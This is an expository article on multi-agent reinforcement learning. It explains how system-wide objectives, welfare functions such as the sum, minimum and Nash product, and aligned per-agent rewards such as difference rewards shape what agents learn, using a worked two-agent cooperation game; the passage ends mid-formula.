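# Loss functions defined over system-wide outcomes in multi-agent learning

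## Training an agent on what happens to everyone

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. The agents may be the two paddles in a video game, routers passing packets through a network, or language models dividing up a piece of work. A designer can train each agent on its own score, such as the points it wins or the delay in delivering its packets. Alternatively, the designer can train every agent on a score for the whole system, such as the total of all the agents' points or the result of the worst-performing agent.

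The choice of reward alone can change what the agents learn. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues showed this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), where they trained a separate neural network for each paddle in the video game Pong. Under the usual scoring, an agent received +1 for putting the ball past its opponent and −1 for missing it, and both networks learned to score and to serve quickly. The researchers then changed only the reward for scoring, from +1 to −1, so that both agents lost a point whenever the ball left play. The networks learned to keep the ball going, mostly by passing it straight across the screen without touching the walls.

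### Policies, returns and gradient steps

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's numerical weights. The agent receives rewards, each a single number, and their total over an episode is its return. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning researchers train agents to increase the return, while practitioners elsewhere in machine learning usually speak of reducing a loss. A loss defined over a system-wide outcome is the negative of a reward defined over the same outcome.

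The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. At every step the environment is in some state, each agent sees all or part of that state, and all of them choose actions at the same moment. The combined actions, together with chance, determine the next state and the reward that each agent receives. An agent's return therefore depends on everyone's policy. If π = (π₁, …, πₙ) stands for the joint policy, meaning the full list of policies, then agent i's expected return is

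Uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, a₀, a₁, a₂ are the actions of all the agents at those steps, rᵢ is agent i's reward, and E denotes the average over chance in the environment and in the policies. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write the same quantity as Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), with π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the other agents. That notation makes the difficulty easy to see, since agent i can adjust πᵢ and nothing else.

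Training adjusts the policy through many gradient steps. The gradient measures how fast the expected return changes as each weight of the policy changes slightly, and each step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the return. The other agents are taking gradient steps too, so an action that brought a high return early in training may bring a low one later, even though the rules of the environment have not changed. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe the other agent's learning, from one agent's point of view, as a non-stationary environment, one whose behaviour shifts over time.

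### A game for two agents

A small game illustrates most of what follows. Two agents each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Agent 1 gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever agent 2 does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if agent 2 cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if agent 2 defects. The same holds for agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it gives each agent 2 points, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

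A situation like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly though all would do better if all cooperated, is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give the usual formal conditions, and the game meets all of them. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a higher reward than mutual defection (4 against 2), cooperating with a defector (4 against 1), or taking turns at exploiting each other (4 against an average of 3). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator gives more than cooperating with it (5 against 4), and fear is present when defecting against a defector gives more than cooperating with it (2 against 1). A game with both, like this one, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With only greed it is Chicken, and with only fear it is a Stag Hunt.

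In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed measuring how much a system loses by settling at an equilibrium. Their measure, now known as the price of anarchy, is the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome for the system. The paper, first presented in 1999, studied network traffic in which each sender picks its route selfishly, and it compared costs. For payoffs, the ratio is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In the two-agent game, the best total is 8 and the equilibrium total is 4, so the price of anarchy is 2.

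### Two objectives, two gradients

Suppose now that the agents learn. Let x be the probability that agent 1 cooperates and y the probability that agent 2 does. These two numbers are the whole of the agents' policies. Agent 1's expected payoff is each entry in the table multiplied by the probability of reaching it:

U₁ = 4xy + 1·x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 2(1 − x)(1 − y)

Multiplying out, the terms in xy cancel (4 − 1 − 5 + 2 = 0), which leaves

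U₁ = 2 − x + 3y

and, by symmetry, U₂ = 2 − y + 3x. Agent 1's gradient on its own payoff is the rate at which U₁ changes with x, and that is −1 whatever the value of y. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 3 points to agent 1, but the term 3y does not move when x moves, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. An agent trained on its own payoff learns to defect.

Adding the two payoffs gives the system objective, here the total:

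W = U₁ + U₂ = 4 + 2x + 2y

W changes with x at a rate of +2, because agent 1 still loses 1 point by cooperating but the 3 points agent 2 gains now count too. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate. Its loss was −U₁ before and is now −W, and the slopes of these two losses with respect to x have opposite signs.

If both agents start with an even chance of cooperating, x = y = 0.5, each expects a payoff of 3. With steps of one tenth of the gradient, agents trained on their own payoffs move to 0.4, then 0.3, and reach 0 after five steps. Each agent's step raises its own payoff by 0.1, but the other agent's identical step lowers it by 0.3, so both payoffs fall with every step and end at 2. Agents trained on the total move to 0.7, then 0.9, and the third step stops at 1 because a probability can't go higher. Each then has a payoff of 4.

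Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed this kind of learning for every game with two agents and two actions. They proved that when both gradients are constant, as they are here, the agents' policies move to a corner of the range of possible policies, and that this corner is a Nash equilibrium. The result applies to both calculations, because replacing the payoffs with their total creates a new game in which mutual cooperation is the equilibrium.

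The gradients are constant only because of the payoffs chosen. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 6 instead of 5, agent 1's gradient would be −1 − y on its own payoff and 3 − 2y on the total. The sizes would then depend on agent 2, though the signs would not. Singh and colleagues make a more serious simplification by assuming that each agent knows both payoff tables and sees the other's current probabilities. In practice, agents mostly have to estimate their gradients from the rewards they receive, and the estimates can be poor.

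### From team theory to deep learning

Economists studied groups with a common objective well before anyone trained such groups. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of them in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. He places the theory between the study of individual decisions under uncertainty and the theory of games. M. J. Beckmann applied it to airline reservations in an early paper (1958). Groves, in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), considered the model particularly suited to large organisations, including centrally planned economies. The theorist worked out the best decision rules for all the members jointly, in advance, from a model of the problem, so the members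 did not learn by trial and error.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to do without the model. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) considers large systems with little or no central control, such as constellations of satellites, communication networks and power grids. A "world utility" rates the history of the whole system, and each agent uses reinforcement learning to increase its own "private utility". Their central question was which private utilities would lead the agents to produce a high world utility. They called this an inverse problem because the designer knows what the whole system should do and has to find rewards for the parts, whereas economists and biologists mostly start from the behaviour of the parts and work out what the whole will do.

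Regulators face a version of the same task. Wolpert and Tumer's example is antitrust law, which changes the incentives of firms that already have motives. The designer of artificial agents has more freedom because the agents have no prior motives. But they can still work at cross-purposes, and Wolpert and Tumer were thinking particularly of the tragedy of the commons, in which individual greed lowers the utility of the whole system.

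Deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies or value estimates with large neural networks, let researchers study these questions in richer environments. The Pong agents of 2015 learned from raw screen images. Two years later, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built games in which cooperating and defecting are, as in life, patterns of behaviour over many steps rather than single moves. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Firing earns no reward in itself, but agents trained only on their own apples learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer, and less often when apples were plentiful.

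Much of the later work gives all the agents one reward, which is how Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative branch of the field. A common reward removes the conflict of interest, but the problem is still hard when each agent sees only part of the state. Amato gives the example of two agents that each have two actions and two possible observations. Over five steps, each agent has 31 possible histories, which allows about 2.1 billion deterministic policies per agent and more than four quintillion joint policies. Searching every policy is infeasible for larger problems, so the agents have to learn from samples. Researchers now apply the same methods to teams of language models.

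### What a designer has to decide

Training an agent on what happens to everyone requires choosing what to measure, what signal to give each agent, and how much the agent's own payoff should still count.

The measure has to turn many outcomes into one number. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as W = f(u₁, …, u_N), where the function f combines the utilities of all N agents. The total and the minimum are two such functions, and they can rank outcomes differently. In the two-agent game, the outcome where one agent cooperates and the other defects has a higher total than mutual defection (6 against 4) but a lower minimum (1 against 2). Agents can also score well on a measure without doing what its designer intended. In cooperative Pong, where the agents could only lose points, they learned to delay serving because they could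 not miss the ball until it was in play.

Once W is chosen, there is more than one way to turn it into rewards for the agents. Under a shared reward, every agent receives W. That worked in the two-agent game, but Wolpert and Tumer argued that it scales badly, because each agent's effect on W becomes harder to distinguish from the others' as the number of agents grows. Someone also has to compute W centrally and broadcast it. Wolpert and Tumer looked instead for individual rewards that still serve the system, such as the difference reward, which compares W with what it would have been without the agent. Demir and colleagues point out that many methods for encouraging fairness require each agent to see what the others earn, which agents with a limited view often cannot do.

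An agent can also learn from a mixture of its own payoff and the total, (1 − α)Uᵢ + αW, where the altruism weight α is between 0 and 1. Agent 1's gradient rises from −1 at α = 0, where only its own payoff counts, to +2 at α = 1, where only the total counts. (Hao and colleagues instead use α for the weight on the agent's private payoff.) Tampuu and colleagues in effect tried a range of such mixtures in Pong by varying the reward for scoring between −1 and +1 while keeping the reward for missing the ball at −1. A scoring reward of 0 weights the competitive and cooperative schemes equally.

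## Turning the state of a whole system into one number

In the two-agent game, the total payoff was an easy choice of system objective because the outcome that maximizes it also gives the agents equal shares. The choice is harder in most systems because different outcomes suit different agents. The rule for combining the agents' utilities, which economists call a welfare function, then determines which outcome the agents learn to reach.

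### Five rules

The simplest rule is the sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, which economists call utilitarian and usually trace to Jeremy Bentham. A designer who wants some agents to count for more can use a weighted sum, W = c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ, where no weight is negative.

The minimum, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ), counts only the worst-off agent. Maximising this minimum is often called maximin, an approach economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

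The Nash product, W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, comes from John Nash's work on bargaining and requires positive utilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximising the product is the same as maximising log u₁ + … + log uₙ. Network engineers call this proportional fairness. A small gain to agent i raises the sum by about the gain divided by uᵢ, so the same gain counts five times as much for an agent with 1 point as for an agent with 5.

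The generalised Gini function weights each utility by its rank, not by which agent it belongs to. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight: W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) used weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in its experiments. Equal weights would reduce the function to the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility would reduce it to the minimum.

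The rules score the outcomes of the two-agent game as follows.

| Payoffs | Sum | Weighted sum (2 for agent 1, 1 for agent 2) | Minimum | Nash product | Generalised Gini (1/2, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate: 4, 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates: 5, 1 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates: 1, 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Both defect: 2, 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

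All five rank mutual cooperation first, and only the minimum ranks mutual defection above exploitation. But if agent 1's weight in the weighted sum is more than three times agent 2's, the weighted sum instead ranks first the outcome where agent 1 exploits agent 2.

A family of rules called alpha-fairness covers the range between these positions. It sums uᵢ^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) over the agents, where a larger ρ means a stronger aversion to inequality. (The literature writes this parameter as α, which is unrelated to the altruism weight.) At ρ = 1 the logarithm of uᵢ replaces each term, and the rule is equivalent to the Nash product. By ρ = 2 the order of mutual defection and exploitation has reversed, with scores of −1 and −1.2. As ρ grows without limit, the rule approaches the minimum, with ties settled by the next-worst-off agent.

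A measure of inequality is safe as a training target only in combination with something that rewards making everyone better off. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same. It is therefore 0 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, although cooperation gives each agent twice as much. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which two agents have losses of 1 and 2 under one outcome and 3 each under another. The index is 1/6 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, so minimising it selects the outcome that both agents like less.

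### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

Each rule also depends on an assumption about what the payoffs mean. Suppose agent 2's payoffs are measured in a smaller unit, making each number ten times as large. Mutual cooperation then gives (4, 40), mutual defection (2, 20), and the two lopsided outcomes (5, 10) and (1, 50). The sum is highest at (1, 50), where agent 2 exploits agent 1. The minimum is highest at (5, 10), where agent 1 exploits agent 2. The Nash products are 160, 40, 50 and 50, each ten times its old value, so their ranking is unchanged. The game has not changed either, so a designer should use the sum or the minimum only if there is some reason to think the two agents' payoffs are comparable.

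*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a design procedure for engineers. It draws on social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking. The procedure starts from two axioms. The Pareto principle requires the ranking to place one outcome above another if every agent does better under it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how the agents rate those two. Given these axioms and a mild continuity condition, the whole ranking must come from a single function of the agents' utilities alone.

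The axioms allow more than one function. Which one it is depends on which changes of scale should not matter, and that depends on what the designer can compare.

| What the designer can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Any increasing rescaling, the same for all agents | Minimum |
| Gains within one agent only | A separate unit and a separate zero for each agent | Nash product of gains over a benchmark |
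| Gains across agents, but not levels | A common unit, with a separate zero for each agent | Weighted sum |
| Both gains and levels across agents | A common unit and a common zero | Average adjusted for inequality |

If the designer knows only who is worse off, the axioms also allow rules based on the best-off agent or the one in the middle, so singling out the worst-off agent requires a further condition favouring equality. If the designer can't compare agents at all, the axioms allow only dictatorship, where one agent's utility decides everything. Shilov and colleagues avoid this by relaxing independence so that the ranking may depend on one fixed benchmark outcome, which leads to the Nash product of gains over that benchmark. The generalised Gini function belongs in the last row of the table. For two agents and weights of 1/2 and 1/4, it equals three quarters of the average payoff minus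 one eighth of the gap between the payoffs.

The choice of benchmark can change which outcome scores higher. In the table of scores above, the benchmark is 0 for both agents, and exploitation beats mutual defection by 5 to 4. With a benchmark of 0.9, the gains from exploitation are 4.1 and 0.1, with a product of 0.41, while mutual defection gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. In a traffic example, Shilov and colleagues use the delays that drivers would suffer with no control, reasoning that this is what happens if negotiations fail. The equivalent in the two-agent game would be 2 points each, which would rule out any outcome where an agent does worse than under mutual defection.

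Another example is irrigation. Farmers grow different crops on different land, so nobody can say how much a cubic metre of water is worth to one farmer compared with another, which is a reason to use the Nash product. Farmers also hold different water rights, which can enter as exponents on their gains. If the benchmark is no water at all, the solution gives each farmer a share of the water equal to their share of the rights, as many water authorities already do.

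A simulation by Hall and colleagues shows how far the rules diverge in practice. In it, a server divides a fixed amount of transmitting power among three video streams. The sum gives the power to the streams that turn it into frames most efficiently, leaving little or none for the others. The Nash product gives each stream equal power, at least until one reaches its full frame rate. The minimum equalises the frame rates, however much power the stream with the weakest connection needs.

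Comparability also limits how W can be used. Shilov and colleagues prove that if the zero of each agent's scale is arbitrary, the only meaningful calculations with a sum are ratios of differences, such as "this change is worth twice as much as that one". The price of anarchy is instead a ratio of two values of W, so it depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the two-agent game would lower it from 2 to 28/24, or about 1.17, without changing any agent's incentives. The price of anarchy is therefore meaningful only for quantities with a meaningful zero, such as travel times.

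### Averaging before or after

There are two ways to apply a welfare function to payoffs that vary from round to round: apply it to each round and average the results, or average each agent's payoffs and apply it to those averages. Suppose two agents alternate between payoffs of (5, 1) and (1, 5). The minimum is 1 in every round, so the average of the minimum is 1. But each agent averages 3 points, so the minimum of the averages is 3. Each round looks exploitative on its own, even though the agents do equally well in the long run. The order makes no difference for the sum, which is 6 either way.

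The order can change what the agents learn. Suppose both agents in the two-agent game receive the minimum of the two payoffs as their reward in each round. With x and y again as the probabilities of cooperating, the expected reward is

4xy + x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + 2(1 − x)(1 − y) = 2 − x − y + 4xy

and its slope with respect to x is 4y − 1. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate only if agent 2 already cooperates more than a quarter of the time. If both start at 0.2, both learn to defect, although the rule puts mutual cooperation first. The reason is that a lone cooperator pulls the minimum down from 2 to 1. Under the sum the slope was +2 everywhere, and under the Nash product of each round's payoffs it is 10y + 1, which is also always positive.

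When chance is involved as well as time, there are more possible orders in which to combine the costs. Hall and colleagues illustrate them with a task that someone must do twice. If one agent does it alone, that agent's cost is 10 and the other's is 0, and if they split it, each agent's cost is 8. The welfare function is the larger of the two agents' costs, which the designer wants to keep low. The possible scores are as follows.

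| What the rule scores | Split both times | Take turns | Flip a coin each time | Flip once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected cost at each stage, added up | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest actual cost at each stage, added up and averaged | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest expected total cost | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest actual total cost, averaged | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Flipping a coin each time gives both agents the same prospects, but half the time one agent ends up with both tasks and a cost of 20. Only the bottom row distinguishes this from taking turns while still allowing the agents to compensate each other over time. Scoring the actual costs at each stage makes splitting look best, although splitting costs each agent 16 in total and taking turns costs each only 10. Hall and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated dividing spare buses between a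 city and a suburb over a week. Both zones accumulated less benefit when the minimum was applied day by day than when it was applied to longer-run or expected benefits.

### Learning when rewards do not add up

The orders that look best in this example are harder to learn from. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This works because a return is a sum, so rewards already collected don't affect which action is best now.

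If the objective is the minimum of the agents' totals, earlier rewards can change which joint action is best, even when the game stays the same. Suppose the agents play the two-agent game twice, and the first round gave (5, 1). If the second agent now exploits the first, the rewards are (1, 5) and the totals are 6 and 6. Mutual cooperation would bring the totals to 9 and 5, which is worse because the minimum is lower. If the first round gave (4, 4) instead, mutual cooperation is better, with totals of 8 and 8 rather than 5 and 9.

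Hall and colleagues restore the step-by-step structure by adding each agent's running total to the state, but this gives the learner a much larger set of states to handle. A designer can avoid the problem by applying the welfare function at every step, which makes W an ordinary reward. However, the objective then ignores whether an agent that does badly early on is compensated later.

Another approach replaces the objective with a linear approximation for the length of one update. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic*, Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2022) describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. An ordinary return is a sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. When the objective is non-linear, they use its slope with respect to each frequency as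 a "shadow reward". Ordinary methods can work with this reward as long as the agents recompute it whenever their policies change. They prove that the agents' policies approach a point where the gradient is zero. In their set-up, the team's objective is the average of the agents' separate utilities, which can be non-linear. This excludes objectives that take a minimum or a product across agents. Every agent also has to see the state of the whole system.

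Zimmer and colleagues do allow the welfare function to be non-linear across individuals. They apply it to expected returns, W = φ(J₁, …, J_D), where J_k is the expected return of user k and φ is the welfare function. The gradient for agent i then follows from the chain rule:

∂W/∂θᵢ = Σₖ (∂φ/∂Jₖ) · (∂Jₖ/∂θᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights of agent i's policy. The second factor is an ordinary policy gradient for user k. The first is a number that says how much user k's gains currently count. In the two-agent game, with agent 1 cooperating with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1, the expected payoffs are 1.4 and 4.6. Under the generalised Gini function, agent 1's slope is 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0.25 and agent 2's is 1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × (−1) = 1.25. Both agents learn to cooperate more, but the push on the one that has been defecting is five times as strong. Under the sum, both slopes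 would be 2.

An agent in a distributed system sees only its own users' rewards. Zimmer and colleagues therefore have each agent estimate how much better its users did than expected and send the estimate to the others. Since these estimates mix the effects of all the agents' actions, an agent can unlearn useful behaviour because of something another agent did. To prevent this, they give each agent two networks. The first learns to serve the agent's own users, and the second takes the first's suggestions as input and learns to raise W. The agents begin training by acting on the first network, then shift gradually to the second, which they use all the time from halfway through training.

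The table gives the average results of a test in which four agents on a grid had to share a single resource. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' utilities divided by their mean, so a lower figure means more equality.

| Training objective | Share of time resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest utility | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
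| Generalised Gini | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Alpha-fairness (ρ = 0.9) | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Generalised Gini, messages to neighbours only | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Alpha-fairness, messages to neighbours only | 0.94 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

When each agent was trained on its own reward, one of them monopolised the resource. Training with the generalised Gini function gave the agents nearly equal shares but left the resource idle 9% of the time. Most of the fairness disappeared when agents could exchange messages only with neighbours, defined in this test as agents at most one square away, because agents that can't find out how the others are doing have little basis for making way for them.

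A single network did just as well as two on this simple task. Two networks helped in a harder game with ten agents, in which agents that collect more resources become larger and faster and so collect even more. Zimmer and colleagues also trained nine traffic lights on a three-by-three grid of intersections. Lights trained to minimise the waiting time at their own intersection did worse overall than a fixed timetable, while those trained on the generalised Gini function had the lowest waiting times. An earlier method that aims for a low coefficient of variation made waiting times more equal than random switching did, but it had the longest total wait, which is the danger of targeting inequality alone. Alpha-fairness does not work for the traffic lights because its formula needs positive rewards and theirs are negative.

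Zimmer and colleagues' theory is weakest where agents affect each other most. They assume that each user's utility depends on one agent, and they prove only that learning comes within some distance of the best policy. That distance grows with the effects of agents on one another's users, and they acknowledge that neglecting these effects is not reasonable when agents are interdependent. In the two-agent game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 3, so the neglected effect would be the larger one.

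### Stability as the objective

Operators of power grids and roads also want the system to stay steady. A designer can score steadiness by the negative variance of some quantity z, such as the speed of traffic, with W = −(1/T) Σₜ (zₜ − z̄)², where z̄ is the average of z over T steps. Variance alone is a poor objective because it is zero even when two agents always defect.

A target state avoids this problem. The objective is then the negative sum of squared distances from the target, W = −Σₜ ‖xₜ − x*‖², where xₜ is the system's state and x* the target. Hall and colleagues suggest using a welfare function to choose x* from the states in which the system can remain, then steering towards it. But even the best steady state can be worse than a cycle. If exploiting a cooperator gave 8 points instead of 5, agents that took turns exploiting each other would average 4.5 each, against 4 for steady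 cooperation, and a penalty on variance would discourage this.

Often any state within safe limits is acceptable. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), each household with a battery is an agent, and its reward includes a large penalty whenever the voltage leaves the permitted range. Violations are rare and moderate actions don't cause them, so the reward is usually the same whatever the agent does, and the agent has little to learn from. The voltage at one house also depends on how much power the neighbours draw, so an agent's penalty may have little to do with its own action.

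The reward in *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024) includes a small penalty for voltages inside the limits and a larger one the further they move outside. It also penalizes cutting some customers' solar output more than others'. A single number therefore covers both stability and fairness, and the designer has to decide how to weight them. The designer can instead treat the voltage limits as constraints, separate from the reward. In *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024), this approach kept the voltage under control for more of the time and reduced its deviations.

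Sometimes an existing measure, such as energy use, already reflects the instability. In dense motorway traffic, small disturbances grow into waves of braking and accelerating that travel backwards through the line of cars and waste fuel. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training a small percentage of vehicles, which are automated, to smooth out these waves in order to lower energy use.

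Hall and colleagues tested welfare functions under hard safety limits by simulating households with batteries on a shared power grid. For six hours, they reduced the capacity of the line serving three of the households. The controller used a model of the grid, rather than trial-and-error learning, to plan several hours ahead, carried out the first step, and then planned again. In the plans, the sum left nearly all the extra cost with the households behind the restricted line, while the Nash product and the minimum spread it over everyone. But the total costs households actually paid were 4% higher under the Nash product than under the sum, and 13% higher under the minimum. The minimum also left the hardest-hit household with a larger burden than the sum did. A plan can impose a cost on a household now and compensate it later, but a controller that keeps replanning may never carry out the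 compensation.

### Who chooses the weights

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes a general case for training on welfare. It focuses mainly on systems that make predictions about people, but its argument also applies to any trained system that divides something scarce. In its example, a school has money to help some students pass an exam. The school trains a model to predict which students the help would work for, and admits them. A more accurate model produces more passes, but accuracy doesn't measure how much each student gains from passing or how the benefits are spread. Some of the chosen students may also turn the place down, while others may learn to look more suitable than they are.

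Rosenfeld and Xu write welfare as the average of w(x)·u(x, y; π), where u is the utility that policy π gives to a person with features x and outcome y, and w is the weight on that person. Ordinary accuracy is a special case, in which everyone gets the same utility from a correct prediction and every weight is 1. A developer who maximises accuracy has therefore chosen a welfare function, perhaps without noticing. So has someone who trains a team of agents on their total reward. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that the choice should be explicit, and that learning methods should let a planner, such as a government or a company's management, set the weights.

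One objection is that someone has to set the weights in the sum, the exponents and benchmark in the Nash product, and the strength of the inequality term. Social choice theory narrows the options but leaves these open. Requiring that all agents count alike makes the weights equal, but Rosenfeld and Xu regard equal weights as a value judgement too. They list further criticisms of welfare economics, including its subjectivity, the difficulty of measuring and comparing utilities, its assumption that people behave rationally, and its need for a central planner. They don't rebut these one by one, but describe other approaches as complementary, such as Amartya Sen's, which looks at what people are able to achieve instead of the value of what they get. This is a fair position for a proposal about research priorities, but it doesn't help a designer choose between a weight of 2 and a weight of 4,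 which in the two-agent game determines whether agent 1 should exploit agent 2.

Weights based on need also give people a reason to exaggerate. Rosenfeld and Xu note that if the system favours those who value a correct prediction most, everyone gains by overstating how much they value it. Hall and colleagues prefer quantities the designer can measure directly, and the Nash product makes this easier because each agent's outcome can be in a different unit. In their example of households with solar panels, the grid operator doesn't know what the electricity is worth to each household, but it can still apply the Nash product by metering how much each one exports, provided the benchmark is exporting nothing.

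## Giving each agent a reward that serves the system

Once a designer has chosen a system objective W, each agent still needs a reward to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer set two tests for this reward. It should be aligned, meaning that an agent that raises its own reward also raises W. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mostly on the agent's own actions.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, compare the problem to paying employees. Stock options make what is good for the company good for the employee too, but they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

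### Alignment and learnability

Suppose agent i switches from action aᵢ to action aᵢ′ while the other agents' actions, a₋ᵢ, stay the same. Its reward gᵢ is aligned (Wolpert and Tumer's word is "factored") if, for every such switch,

gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) > gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) if and only if W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) > W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Rewards that add up to W can still lead agents to lower it. In the two-agent game, the agents' payoffs add up to the total, but an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 point and lowers the total by 2. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) also reject as insufficient a more tempting condition, that any change improving every agent's reward at once must improve W. Rewards that add up to W always meet this condition, but the agents can still drive W to its minimum.

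A designer can make an aligned reward by subtracting from W any quantity D that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The proof takes two lines:

gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = [W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − D(a₋ᵢ)] − [W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − D(a₋ᵢ)]

= W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

When an agent switches actions, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as W does. Wolpert and Tumer (2002) use this argument to show that difference rewards are aligned in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. D can depend on the other agents in any way, so the designer can choose D to cancel as much of their influence on the reward as possible.

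Learnability measures how much of that influence remains by dividing the reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action by its sensitivity to everyone else's. In the two-agent game, W = 4 + 2x + 2y, where x and y are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. W changes equally fast with x and y, so the ratio for agent 1 is 1. Subtracting 4 + 2y, the total when agent 1 defects, leaves a reward of 2x, which doesn't depend on agent 2. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that the subtraction leaves the numerator unchanged and usually makes the denominator much smaller.

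The other agent's influence disappears completely only because the two agents' effects on the total are additive. If an agent got 6 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the same subtraction would leave (3 − 2y)x, which still depends on agent 2. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert note that in general the agents' rewards cannot all be both aligned and completely independent of the other agents.

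### Three agents and two zones

The main candidate rewards differ in a slightly larger example. Three agents each choose to cover either zone A, worth 10, or zone B, worth 3. A zone counts once however many agents cover it, so the best possible total is 13.

With a shared reward, all three agents receive the total. Under equal division, the agents in a zone split its value. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) points out that this kind of reward needs only local information: the value of the agent's own choice and the number of agents who made the same choice.

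The difference reward is W minus what W would have been if the agent had taken a fixed default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The default is often no action, which amounts to removing the agent. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would be if he had never been born.

The aristocrat utility compares the agent's action with its own average action. If the agent takes action b with probability pᵢ(b), then

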